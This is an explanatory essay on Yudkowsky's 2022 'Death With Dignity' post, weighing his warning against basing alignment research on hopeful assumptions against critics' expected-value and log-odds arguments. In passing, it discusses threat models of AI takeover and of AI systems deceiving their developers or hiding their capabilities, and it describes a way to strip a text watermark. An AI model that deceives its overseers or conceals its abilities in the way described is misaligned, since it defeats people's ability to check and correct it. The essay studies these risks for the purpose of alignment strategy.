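# Yudkowsky's warning against choosing alignment work by assuming the hopeful case

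## What did Yudkowsky warn against?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers, or humanity, intend, even when the system is more capable than the people in charge of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the field's founders and among its most pessimistic members. In 2000 he set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and its mission is to develop formal tools for designing and analysing general-purpose AI systems, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. In an April 2024 newsletter, however, MIRI (2024) named public communication and policy change as its new top priority.

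On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on the discussion forum LessWrong. In the second half, he answers questions from an imaginary reader. In one of them, the reader reasons that if a certain obstacle is real, we are all dead anyway, so they may as well assume it isn't real and work on a plan that only works without it. This reasoning comes easily to anyone facing a very hard problem with very high stakes, and Yudkowsky told his readers to avoid it. But similar reasoning can look sensible, because effort is only worthwhile where it can change the outcome.

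### The post and its proposal

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that humanity will very probably not survive the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities or more. He hardly argues for this in the essay, but he had given the core of his case in a group conversation that MIRI (2021) published on 11 November of the previous year. He said there that whoever builds AGI first will have between three months and two years before some other group builds it, and that aligning a system powerful enough to stop that other group is too hard to do in that time.

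Yudkowsky pictures the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, flat near zero, steep in the middle and flat again near certainty. He thinks Earth is in the "basement" of the curve, where even doubling the chance of survival takes it "from 0% to 0%". Because people find it hard to stay motivated by a number like that, he suggests they attach their feelings to a different goal, helping humanity die with a little more dignity.

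His examples of dignity are all pieces of useful work. He writes that if Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, had never existed, it would be much more likely that nobody even tried to read an AI system's intentions before it was too late. He also writes that it is more dignified if the managers of an AGI project receive a serious warning and go ahead anyway than if nobody warns them. When the imaginary reader asks whether dignity means accepting death, Yudkowsky replies, "Don't be ridiculous. How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?" Some readers objected to the slogan but not to the strategy behind it. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends the same strategy under a more hopeful name.

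The post's date, April 1, raised doubts about whether Yudkowsky was serious. He added to them in the last answer, where the reader asks if the whole thing is an April Fools' joke and he replies "Why, of course!" before hinting that it may not be. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, addressed these doubts in a later comment, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, both read and endorsed. As far as Bensinger knew, only the title and that last answer were jokes. Bensinger wrote that the rest was an honest account of what Yudkowsky believed and of an attitude he had found motivating, and that "0%" was a loose way of saying a very low number.

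Bensinger also distinguished Yudkowsky's views from MIRI's. A plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, did think the odds were very poor. But MIRI had not given up, and it didn't require its staff to share that estimate or attitude. In his survey of MIRI's researchers a year earlier, the five who answered put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five replies are too few to give a reliable average, but they show that MIRI's researchers didn't all share the view in the post.

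The warning seems best read as one person's sincere advice, based on the assumption that things look very bad. Neither the post nor the clarification gives a figure for how bad, and readers' guesses at what "0%" stood for differed by several orders of magnitude.

### Log odds, and an objection to them

Yudkowsky half-jokingly measures the dignity a person contributes by how much they raise humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each added bit doubles the odds.

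A survival chance of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 0.2% means odds of 1 to 499, which are almost exactly twice as good. That increase adds about one bit on the log-odds scale. Doubling the odds ten times would raise 0.1% to roughly an even chance, and one more doubling would raise it to about 67%. The scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one, and *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) recommends it for cases where a small difference between two probabilities matters more than its size suggests.

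Measuring progress in bits also lets people who disagree about the overall risk agree about how much a research advance reduces it. One commenter on the post imagined a great research success that cuts an optimist's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. The optimist's estimate falls ten times as far in percentage points, but the two gains are about 1.2 and 1.0 bits.

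Another commenter objected that expected log odds make an incoherent goal. Suppose that in one situation humanity has a sure 0.5% chance of survival, and in another a fair coin decides whether the chance is 0.1% or 1%. The coin toss gives an average chance of 0.55%, so anyone who simply wants humanity to survive should prefer it. But its average log odds are about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the sure 0.5%, so a maximiser of expected log odds would turn it down. That maximiser would even prefer a sure 0.32% to the toss. The ranking also depends on when one calculates the log odds, because before the toss the second situation is a 0.55% chance. At low probabilities, finding out which situation one is in lowers expected log odds on average, so the rule can favour not finding out, even though the essay argues for facing reality.

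Yudkowsky replied that log odds are for short-term play and that the long-term goal is still plain probability. He compared this to a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling your money and a 49% chance of losing all of it. The gamble raises expected wealth slightly, but someone who expects to bet again should refuse it, because losing would leave them nothing to bet. It is better to bet a fraction of the money each time, which amounts to maximizing the logarithm of wealth. Similarly, someone who expects many chances to improve humanity's odds of survival a little, and no chance of one big jump, does well to work on raising the log odds until the probability of survival is no longer very low.

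The objector was only partly satisfied, arguing that anyone who really expected to keep gaining log odds should already have raised their estimate of survival to match. But the objector granted that log odds are a sensible guide for gradual improvement, much as a game-playing program can learn from rewards for clearing levels when the real aim is to finish the game. That seems about right, since the objection defeats log odds only as a final goal, and Yudkowsky does not need them to be one.

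His concession weakens the warning, however. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that humanity's odds of survival are 0.1%, and a 10% chance that the problem is much easier than it looks and the odds are 50%. A project that adds one bit in either case raises the probability of survival by 0.1 percentage points in the bleak case and nearly 17 in the hopeful one. Weighted by likelihood, the hopeful case accounts for about 95% of the gain in probability but only a tenth of the gain in bits. A commenter made the same point in general terms, saying that expected value favors aiming at the possibility that your model is wrong and you are nearer the middle of the curve, while the logarithmic scale gives little reason to do so. If probability is what ultimately matters, there is a real reason to focus on the hopeful case, and Yudkowsky needs another argument against doing so.

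### Preparing for an unknown miracle

The phrase about dignity and the idea behind it came from the conversation in early September 2021. An anonymous participant asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign alignment researchers if he could dictate what they worked on. According to MIRI's transcript, he began with "I don't know". He saw no way out through hard work alone, so he thought the remaining option was to hope for a "miracle that violates some aspect of my background model" and prepare for it. He said that preparing for an unknown miracle probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline".

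The "mainline" is the most likely course of events under your own best model. A "miracle" here means a positive model violation, which is a favourable development that your model did not predict. Bensinger later stressed that it does not mean an event of negligible probability.

One example Yudkowsky gave of preparation was a way to run sizeable machine-learning projects in secret, staffed by people he or others had vetted. He said any world that received a miracle would plausibly need that capability to use it, so he would want to build it now. For similar reasons, he wished DeepMind would let its researchers keep results private without harming their careers. Even a lucky break in alignment would take time to turn into a working system, and if the intermediate steps were public, less careful groups would build AGI first.

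There are reasons to doubt Yudkowsky's particular proposal. Secret projects have drawbacks, and he admitted he wasn't sure how to set one up. But he chose it because it would help under many different surprises, without his having to guess which of them would come.

### The clever scheme

In the first of two consecutive exchanges labeled Q2 in the April 2022 post, the questioner claims to have "a clever scheme for saving the world" and asks whether to act as if it will work, despite arguments that it is almost certainly doomed. The questioner's excuse is that if those arguments are right and the scheme can't work, "we're all dead anyways".

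This argument has some logic to it. If the obstacle is real, nothing the questioner does makes any difference, so that case gives no reason to prefer one action to another. If it isn't real, the scheme works. Only the second case bears on the choice, so the questioner should choose with it in mind.

Yudkowsky flatly rejects choosing alignment work by assuming the hopeful case, which he calls "an escape route from unpleasant thoughts". To condition on an assumption is to reason and plan as if it were true, whatever its probability. He says anyone who conditions on something "that isn't true on the mainline" has mentally left reality. He thinks people should try to improve the real world, where their efforts will probably fall short, rather than "a fake world you can save more easily".

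This short answer doesn't quite address the question, because the questioner asked how to act and Yudkowsky replies about what to believe. In principle, a person can stake everything on an assumption while knowing it is unlikely, as a card player does when only one card in the deck will save the hand. An assumption that is unlikely under your best model may also be true, since the model may be mistaken, and Yudkowsky himself is hoping for such a mistake when he talks of miracles. The short answer does apply to someone who starts by acting as if the obstacle were absent and ends up no longer thinking about it. Yudkowsky presents it as a quick heuristic and says that more elaborate arguments exist.

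Q2 is about schemes for saving the world and does not mention the choice of research problems. Readers naturally extended it to that choice. One commenter, trying to distinguish a dignified strategy from a clever scheme, described the bad strategy as declaring "open season on adopting optimistic beliefs" because things are hopeless otherwise. Under the good strategy, the field would put most of its energy into ideas that already seem likely to work, or that would work in a wide range of circumstances. Failing that, it would at least choose ideas that need one unusually likely miracle rather than several at once. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky brought up dignity in answer to a question about research priorities, which supports the readers' extension.

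Still, a research project is usually only one part of an effort to save the world, and it may prove useful in several different situations, including bleak ones. The warning applies fully only when a project's whole value depends on an assumption that the researcher does not believe. Someone who expects advanced AI systems to conceal their plans, but studies only oversight methods that work on systems that conceal nothing because they think we are doomed otherwise, is doing what the questioner does. Someone who studies the same methods because they think concealment is unlikely may be making an ordinary mistake about AI, but they are not relying on an assumption they disbelieve.

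In the other exchange, the questioner sets belief aside and asks what is wrong with the argument as a bet. The questioner reasons that humanity has hope only in the possible worlds (complete ways things might turn out) where the scheme is feasible, and asks why we shouldn't plan for those. This version requires no self-deception, and a quick appeal to dignity doesn't answer it. Yudkowsky's main reply is that the questioner is wrong about what the worlds where humanity survives look like.

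## Why does he reject the argument that only the hopeful worlds count?

### The argument at its strongest

The questioner's argument can be written as an expected-value calculation. Suppose a researcher's scheme needs an assumption A, which has probability p. An action's expected value is p times its value if A is true, plus (1 − p) times its value if A is false. If everyone dies whenever A is false, the second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The size of p doesn't affect this either, as long as it is above zero.

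This reasoning is valid, and people rely on it in ordinary life. If only one drug might work against a patient's fatal illness, the patient has good reason to take it, however poor the odds. *On expected utility, part 2* gives the example of choosing between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. It defends the risky option, which saves ten lives on average, on the grounds that a large enough gain can be worth a predictable loss.

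The argument's weak point is the premise that if A is false, everyone dies whatever anybody does. If humanity has even a small chance of surviving some other way, then some actions are better than others when A is false, so p matters. Yudkowsky disputes the premise by saying that humanity would more probably survive by some other route, and that desperate schemes damage its chances on those routes. He also says that people pile up assumptions and overestimate untested plans, but this shows only that p is lower than the researcher thinks, which would change nothing if the premise were true.

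### One miracle among many

Yudkowsky thinks that if humanity survives, it will mostly be because people kept an accurate picture of a bad situation until their model turned out to be wrong in their favour, and had the resources and sanity to take advantage of it. He considers some favourable surprise much more likely than the specific one that a particular scheme needs.

The chance that at least one of many surprises happens can't be lower than the chance of any one of them. If twenty surprises were equally likely, a preparation that helped with all of them could match a scheme that depends on one, even if it had only about a twentieth of the effect in each case. The premise also can't be true of two rival schemes at once, so if two researchers each believe that humanity survives only if their own scheme works, at least one of them must be wrong.

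Readers made a similar point about the card-game version of the strategy, in which a losing player looks for "outs", developments that would still let them win. A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* warned that people facing AI, unlike card players, can't know all their outs, so someone who plays to the ones they can think of may ruin others they never noticed. Another commenter added that if one of your outs is that the next few turns go better than you fear, it's best to play soundly in general.

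The rest of Yudkowsky's claim is empirical, and he gives no historical cases to support it. The essay's author replied to the commenters that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people probably did identify outs and play to them. That seems right at least for the final stage, since somebody has to build a working system, which requires committing to a particular approach. Preparation that helps a little with each of twenty surprises might not be enough for any of them.

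Yudkowsky's comparison with rocketry creates a further difficulty for his argument. He says that when engineers are fundamentally wrong about a rocket, it usually explodes earlier than they expected, rather than going where they wanted on half the fuel. But if favourable surprises are that rare, waiting for an unknown one is a poor bet too. His argument shows that general preparation is an alternative to a scheme, but not that it is a better one.

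### Losing count

Yudkowsky says that people who reason this way tend not to stop at one assumption. When they meet another unpleasant possibility, they say that they are doomed if it is true, and assume it away as well. Suppose someone makes four assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true given the earlier ones. The chance that all of them so far are true falls from 30% to 9% after the second and 2.7% after the third. Each step feels no bigger than the one before, but after the fourth the person is planning for a situation that has only a 0.8% chance of being real.

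The words "given the earlier ones" matter a lot because one assumption can make the others more likely. If the first assumption is that alignment is a much easier problem than it looks, the others may almost follow from it. If the first has a 30% chance of being true, and each of the other three has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, all four are true about 15% of the time. So someone defending a hopeful plan can answer the objection that its improbabilities multiply by explaining why the assumptions are likely to be true together.

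Yudkowsky says that if expected utility ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person would get to do so "exactly one" time. One commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* remembered him saying that you can do this approximately once without it being a bad idea, and found that plausible but was "slightly philosophically confused" about it. The confusion is reasonable, because the mathematics doesn't set the limit at one. Anyone can join four assumptions with "and" and call them one assumption without changing their combined probability.

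The rule is still useful, even if "exactly one" is too precise. The researcher bet on A because the scheme would work if A were true. If they later find that it also needs B, that reasoning was mistaken, and they should compare the scheme, at its new and lower probability, with everything they set aside when they first bet on A. Assuming B and carrying on skips that comparison, and the rule helps them notice the omission.

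The kind of assumption also matters. The essay on outs distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. Any successful plan probably needs several things to go right, so it seems legitimate to work on one of them while doubting that the others will happen. For example, in nearly every future where alignment research saves humanity, researchers have time to finish some of it. Assuming that they will have time therefore rules out few of the futures in which the research could matter, even if having enough time is unlikely.

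The evidence that people really do lose count is anecdotal. One reader of the April 2022 post recognised the habit from a conversation at a meetup in Paris. Another, a final-year computer science student at MIT, wrote that the post had convinced two of a group of three friends not to work on AI or alignment. A commenter who noted that many researchers find Yudkowsky wildly overconfident replied that assuming the whole alignment problem isn't real was an extreme instance of what Yudkowsky was criticising. The argument can lead people to leave the field as well as to work on a doomed project.

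### How 40% becomes 0%

Yudkowsky distinguishes a first-order estimate, the chance a plan seems to have on its face, from a second-order estimate, which allows for optimism and unforeseen trouble. He thinks the two differ enormously in alignment because nobody has built such systems before and some of the forces at work push against the designers. If a scheme seemed certain to work in theory, even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice. He would give a 0% chance to a scheme that seemed to have a 40% chance.

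*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a later essay on AI far more capable than people, illustrates the same idea with space probes. Engineers can't reach a probe to repair it after launch. The essay describes a hypothetical cheerful team that dismisses this problem because its probe has an antenna for software updates. Giving such a team even a 10% chance of landing the probe "seems crazy", because good engineers need extreme caution to succeed even some of the time.

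Yudkowsky's two figures don't fit a proportional discount. If practical difficulties halved every estimate, the scheme that seemed certain would drop to 50%, but the 40% scheme would drop only to 20%, rather than to roughly zero. A fixed penalty in log odds fits better, though this is a reconstruction, since Yudkowsky gives no formula. Suppose "certain" means 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. Dividing those odds by 99, a penalty of about 6.6 bits, gives an even chance. The same penalty reduces a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3, to about 0.7%.

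The result depends heavily on what "certain" means. If it means 95%, the same method lowers 40% to about 3.4%, and if it means 99.9%, to less than 0.1%. One reason to expect a steep drop is that a scheme that looks 40% likely to work already has problems its inventor can see, and a domain with visible problems probably has hidden ones too. But the size of the drop is a guess about how hard alignment is, which is much of what Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about.

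A firmer reason to distrust the best-looking plan applies even to people with no optimistic bias. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called it the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. If someone's estimates are right on average, some will still be too high and others too low by chance. The option with the highest estimate is likely to be one they overestimated, so if they pick it, they should expect it to fall short of the estimate.

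If ten schemes each have a true 10% chance of working, and an assessor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two bits, the best-looking scheme will on average appear about three bits better than it is. That makes a 10% chance look nearly even. With a hundred such schemes, the best-looking one will typically appear to have a chance of nearly 80%.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what one already knows about how good such options usually are. In this example, that would bring the winner back down to 10%, far below its apparent chance but far above zero. The curse is therefore a reason to discount a 40% estimate, but not to always treat it as meaningless. The size of the discount depends on how noisy the estimates are and how often such schemes work. The curse also applies to general preparations if people choose them because they look best.

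Critics dispute how untested the domain is. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, expects researchers to learn a great deal about alignment by running experiments and seeing what fails. A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes this, along with Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky blurs the claim that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that experiments and failures before then teach nothing. If Christiano is right, researchers can reduce the penalty by testing parts of a scheme in advance, as aerospace engineers do.

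Low estimates can be wrong too. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky says that people who plan their lives around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff almost always fail, unless they have underestimated the chance. His example of an underestimated chance comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and tried to get Enrico Fermi to take it seriously. Fermi called it a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. The example shows the danger of treating a modest chance as zero, though the comparison with alignment is imperfect, since a chain reaction depended on a fact about uranium and an alignment scheme has to succeed at many steps.

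Doubts about one's own judgement also apply to predictions of doom. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a secular solstice celebration, distinguishes the probability of survival inside one's best model from one's overall probability, which allows for the model being wrong and may be considerably higher. Yudkowsky accepts this in principle when he talks of miracles, but a reader who remembers only "40% means 0%" could easily forget it.

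### Damage to everyone else's chances

Yudkowsky's last objection is that such schemes are usually harmful. He thinks they come from the sort of people who answer criticism by saying everyone is doomed otherwise, and that the schemes draw resources away from work that could help humanity use an unexpected opportunity. Lying to raise money is one of his examples. A group that has deceived its supporters about how much hope there is will struggle to regain their trust when it suddenly needs them to coordinate.

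Inflated estimates matter because of this objection. Suppose that everything else people are doing gives humanity a 2% chance of survival, and that a scheme would cut this to 1.5% by taking away talented staff and making the field look foolish. If the scheme has a 40% chance of saving everyone, losing half a percentage point hardly matters. But if its real chance is 0.7%, the loss cancels most of the gain, and slightly more damage would make the scheme worse than not trying it.

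How often this happens is again an empirical question. One commenter on the essay about outs argued that a damaging plan is much easier to invent than a successful one, so persuading even a few people that they need desperate measures could do enough harm to outweigh the good done by many others. The essay's author replied that people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That is weak reassurance, since the attack killed people even though the cult botched it.

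The objection is also weak against a modest research project that wastes a few years of someone's time if it fails. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he wrote in the comments on his post that he was "a lot more cheerful" about desperate long shots that don't destroy the remaining hope when they fail.

### Does the most likely future have special standing?

Yudkowsky also objects that the questioner relies on something false "on the mainline", which is a separate problem. About a month before the post, MIRI opened a public discussion of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a series of debates between Yudkowsky and other researchers. One participant asked why many people seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd" instead of describing the future they actually expected.

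Rohin Shah, who works on alignment at DeepMind, replied that when he says something may happen, he means he gives it a non-trivial probability. For him, "the probability distribution is all there is", and no other rule pushes a 5% chance down to zero. An ideal reasoner would keep a list of hypotheses and update them all on the evidence. People can't do that fully, but Shah saw no reason for them to concentrate on a single future instead. He preferred to think through several plausible ones and check that his probabilities were consistent. Christiano added that any future described in enough detail is improbable, so a mainline is really a spread of worlds that are each unlikely.

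Other participants in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* discussion defended thinking about the mainline, or likeliest future, as a check on vague thinking. If someone claimed to be imagining a number that is both odd and even, asking for an example would expose the mistake. A hopeful story about AI can likewise combine features that are plausible separately but can't all be true, and telling the story in full may reveal the contradiction. One defender pointed out that the example doesn't have to be probable overall. The argument is therefore a good reason to describe concrete futures, including hopeful ones, but not a reason to focus effort on the likeliest one.

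Shah's objection therefore seems correct, and Yudkowsky's warning is stronger without the mainline. The questioner can reasonably consider unlikely worlds, but is wrong to drop their probabilities. Someone who gives A a 5% chance can weigh a plan that needs A against other plans, and can lower the figure to 1% after bad news. But treating A as true in effect gives it a probability of 1, which no evidence can lower under Bayes' rule.

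Yudkowsky will support a long shot on these terms. When a commenter asked about making people more intelligent so they could solve the problem, he replied that he didn't think there would be time but would favour starting anyway.

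## When is it right to work on the worlds where effort can matter?

The more careful critics of the warning also want researchers to weigh long shots against the alternatives, and they don't ask anyone to believe that alignment is easy. They rightly say that worlds a researcher can't change shouldn't influence their choice of work. They also tend to say that this favours research on problems that look solvable, but whether it does depends on how likely each line of research is to help, and by how much.

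### Adding up the worlds

The expected-value calculation for a single assumption extends to any number of possible worlds. A project's expected value is the sum, over all the worlds, of each world's probability times the change the project makes to humanity's chance of survival there. A world where the project doesn't change that chance adds zero to the sum, however likely it is.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is easy and needs no special effort, a 20% chance that it is moderately hard, and a 50% chance that it is very hard. Project A would raise the chance of survival by 5 percentage points, but only if alignment is moderately hard. Project B would raise it by 1 point, but only if alignment is very hard. Project A therefore raises the overall chance of survival by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, and Project B raises it by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points. The researcher should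 choose A, even though alignment is more likely to be very hard than moderately hard, and can do so without believing anything false.

Suppose that medium worlds really have a probability of only 2%, and hard worlds 68%. Then A is worth 0.1 points and B is worth 0.68. If A also loses 0.2 points in hard worlds, perhaps because it takes staff away from other work, it leaves humanity slightly worse off than doing nothing.

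| Project | Gain if medium worlds are 20% and hard worlds 50% | Gain if medium worlds are 2% and hard worlds 68% |
|---|---|---|
| A, with no side effect | 1.0 points | 0.1 points |
| A, costing 0.2 points in hard worlds | 0.9 points | −0.04 points |
| B | 0.5 points | 0.68 points |

If the probability of easy worlds stays at 30%, A without the side effect beats B whenever the probability of medium worlds is above about 12%. With the side effect, A does net harm when that probability is below about 2.7%. Someone who assumes the world is medium will credit A with 5 points and B with none, whichever column is right, and so will miss the reversal.

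*Different Senses of Alignment By Default*, a recent draft essay, calls the worlds where human choices make the most difference "affectable worlds". (LessWrong's automated filter rejected the draft under a rule against AI-written or AI-edited work, so it has had little scrutiny.) The draft considers views ranging from alignment being guaranteed to its being nearly impossible. It gives a bit less than 50% probability to a view in between, that alignment won't happen by default but a feasible, concerted effort would achieve it. It argues that this possibility can still matter most in deciding what to do, because extra effort is mostly wasted if alignment happens by default, and if alignment is nearly impossible, only halting AI development would help, which would take very difficult international coordination.

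The draft compares interventions by multiplying the probability of a world by the value of an intervention there and by its tractability. This scores an intervention in one world at a time, so it can miss the side effect that makes project A harmful. The draft warns that policies designed for the near-impossible case could backfire if alignment is tractable, but the reverse can also happen. Another version, *Senses of Alignment By Default*, partly corrects for this by recommending that we keep some capacity for the harsher cases, such as monitoring and the groundwork for international agreements, and choose policies that do no harm if alignment turns out to be easier.

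Whether effort can matter in a world also depends on the kind of effort. One reader of the April 2022 post took Yudkowsky's near-zero odds for alignment as given, but thought that a serious attempt to stop AGI through policy had a better than even chance. Others found this far too hopeful, pointing out that the US government had paused funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous, which is much easier to restrict, and had dropped the pause after three years. Even if the sceptics are right, only alignment researchers can leave a world where alignment research is hopeless out of their calculations. That world may still matter a great deal to someone choosing between research and policy.

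### Where progress counts most

A few months before Yudkowsky's post, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a more exact reason for favouring some worlds over others. He supposed that humanity's chance of survival rises along an S-shaped curve as alignment progress catches up with the difficulty of the problem. If the curve is logistic, the gain from a small advance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of survival. This product is 0.25 when p is 50%, and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The same advance therefore raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much in a world where p is 50% as in one where p is 1%, so the 1% world would have to be about 25 times as likely to matter equally.

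Shlegeris concluded that people who think catastrophe is less likely than not should focus on worlds worse than they expect, and that pessimists should focus on worlds better than they expect. He believed the advice to pessimists was Yudkowsky's own view. That advice resembles preparing for an unknown miracle, as long as the pessimist doesn't decide in advance which miracle will happen.

Yudkowsky has also allocated his own effort this way. In the April 2022 post he wrote that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and had partly burned himself out. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard, because he thought effort mattered most on the steep part of the curve. Since he reserves effort in this way himself, he can hardly object in principle to people who direct theirs at the worlds where it makes the most difference.

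Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, replied to Shlegeris that the argument doesn't single out worlds with even odds. If everyone is working on worlds where the risk is 50% and nobody on those where it is 90%, a newcomer should probably work on the 90% worlds. But he also found it plausible that the problem is more tractable where the risk is only 10%, which would favour those worlds if they were equally neglected. The sum depends on how much difference one more person makes, which the shape of the curve only partly determines.

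Another reader objected to counting only survival, because some failures are much worse than others. If it is easy to make AI systems do what their users intend, malicious users will benefit too. In those worlds, alignment research could increase the danger from misuse while doing little to reduce the risk of runaway AI. The sum still works, but we have to multiply each world's probability by the change in how well things go, which is harder to estimate than a chance of survival.

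### Work that helps in more than one world

Projects A and B each help in only one kind of world, but real projects often help in several. Cryptographers design systems as if an eavesdropper reads every message. That assumption is usually false, but a system that works under it also works when nobody is listening. Shlegeris gave this as one reason for making pessimistic assumptions in alignment research, since a solution to the harsh version of a problem also solves the mild version, while the reverse may not be true. If project B also added 1 point in medium worlds, its value under the first set of probabilities would rise from 0.5 points to 0.7.

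Steinhardt, who had written his doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, objected that most of them would probably make the problem "entirely impossible". His example was a Redwood project to make a language model behave well even when an adversary searches for inputs that make it fail. He thought the project could not fully succeed with the techniques then available, but he expected people to learn something from the attempt. He was more hopeful that assumptions based on experiments would keep holding as systems improved, all the way to AGI.

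Steinhardt added that skills, organisations and many ideas carry over between worlds. This gives people a reason to work on problems that seem tractable and relevant whatever the world is like, provided the work is neglected enough that they can build something new. He didn't think this settled the matter, but it does allow a pessimist to take on a tractable problem without assuming a hopeful world.

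MIRI once reasoned along similar lines. When Vanessa Kosoy, a more optimistic alignment theorist, criticised its early emphasis on logic, Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had "looked under some street lights where the light was better", partly to train people on problems where formal criteria would expose wrong answers. Kosoy asked why, if the work was training, MIRI hadn't moved on to something harder once the training had served its purpose. It is fair to ask the same question of anyone who defends an easy project by the skills it builds.

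Feedback is another reason to prefer tractable work. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, wrote in his November 2022 blog post *Reform AI Alignment* that research on existing AI systems was one of the only ways to learn which safety ideas are promising. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the lack of feedback was exactly why he and other pessimists were worried, since people are bad at solving problems without it. He asked how studying the failures of DALL-E, an image generator, would show which methods could align an agent that might be deceiving its makers.

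In a talk with the same title, Aaronson (2023) said that scientific progress usually needs either data or a clear mathematical theory, "something external to yourself that can tell you when you're wrong". He advised starting wherever progress was possible, and added that even if the pessimists were right, "we might as well pursue these opportunities". That sounds like the questioner's reasoning in Yudkowsky's post, except that Aaronson wasn't assuming the pessimists were wrong. He was asking what better agenda they had, and if they have one, his argument gives no reason to ignore it.

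One of Aaronson's projects shows both the appeal and the limits of this advice. He was developing a watermark, a statistical signal hidden in a chatbot's text so that people could prove where the text came from. Failures in such a scheme are easy to find. For example, a student could ask for an essay with the word "pineapple" after every other word, then delete the pineapples to remove the signal. But Aaronson's targets were cheating, spam and impersonation. In a world where the main danger is an AI system that deceives its developers, even a perfect watermark would probably add very little to the chance of survival.

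Christiano shares the worry that researchers choose convenient problems. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published two months after the April 2022 post, he wrote that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers gravitate to whatever is most tractable. Researchers in other fields often choose problems that are just out of reach, but people chose alignment because it matters, so nobody has made sure that it is soluble. Progress on a problem is good evidence that it is tractable, but a researcher still needs a reason to think that solving it would improve humanity's chances.

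### Looking for outs

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, by Jeffrey Ladish, takes the phrase "play to your outs" from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a player who is far behind usually loses by trying to limit the damage. His critics mainly objected that people facing AI, unlike card players, don't know all their outs.

Ladish wrote in the comments that he didn't currently know of any outs either, and that he was working on things an out might require while hoping someone would find one. He suggested that playing to your outs might mostly mean looking for them, by seeking alignment strategies that could work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would buy time. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's general preparation than the card game analogy suggests.

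The objection about unknown outs also applies to the sum over worlds, because people can only add up the worlds they have thought of. One commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* pointed out that people can neglect other routes to survival just by forgetting to ask about them, without ever deciding that none exist. For example, gaining more time could look like an out, and some bad ways of gaining it would seem rational to anyone who had overlooked the alternatives. In the example of project A, this mistake would leave out the 0.2 points lost to the project in hard worlds. It is better to allow roughly for routes nobody has thought of, and for the damage a plan might do to them, than to calculate an exact sum that leaves them out.

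Another commenter doubted that the strategy would work for a large group. A hundred people without shared leadership, each assuming a different hopeful case, might often work at cross purposes. A third defended Yudkowsky's slogan by arguing that people can sometimes tell which of two plans is more dignified when they can't tell which is more likely to prevent extinction. That would be useful if every plan seemed to have almost no chance of success, but it only works if people have good instincts about dignity, and the commenter offered no evidence that they do.

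Ladish's main reply was that too few people were trying to make good plans, which he thought was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation, though Ladish admitted he didn't know how common this was. But discouragement should still be counted, since a project can't help in any world if nobody starts it.

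### How likely are the tractable worlds?

Christiano largely accepts the warning but rejects the pessimism behind it. In a comment on the April 2022 post, he wrote that he disagreed with most of its empirical claims and disliked most of its words. But he liked judging actions by the log odds they add, and he agreed that people often doom themselves from the start by deciding there is only one way to succeed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he also accepted Yudkowsky's point that even if alignment turns out to be easy, it will probably be easy in a different way from the one you picked.

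Christiano's own research focuses on cases where almost everything goes wrong, yet he thinks that much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier worlds. These are consistent, because someone who already expects a fair chance of survival may find that extra effort matters more where things are worse. He also thinks that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, meaning that any one of several might be enough. Five independent hopes with a 10% chance each would give about a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. If a single difficulty, such as AI systems hiding what they can do, could make all five fail, the total might be little more than 10%. People can therefore go wrong by counting one hope several times, as well as by piling up assumptions.

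Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that luck might be enough for humanity to avoid an AI takeover. He put the chance of avoiding one above 10% even if the field working on these risks hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. He hoped that AI systems of roughly human ability would be fairly easy to align with measures people could already describe, such as training some systems to find fault with others or testing systems heavily for bad behaviour. The aligned systems might then help with the harder problem of aligning their successors.

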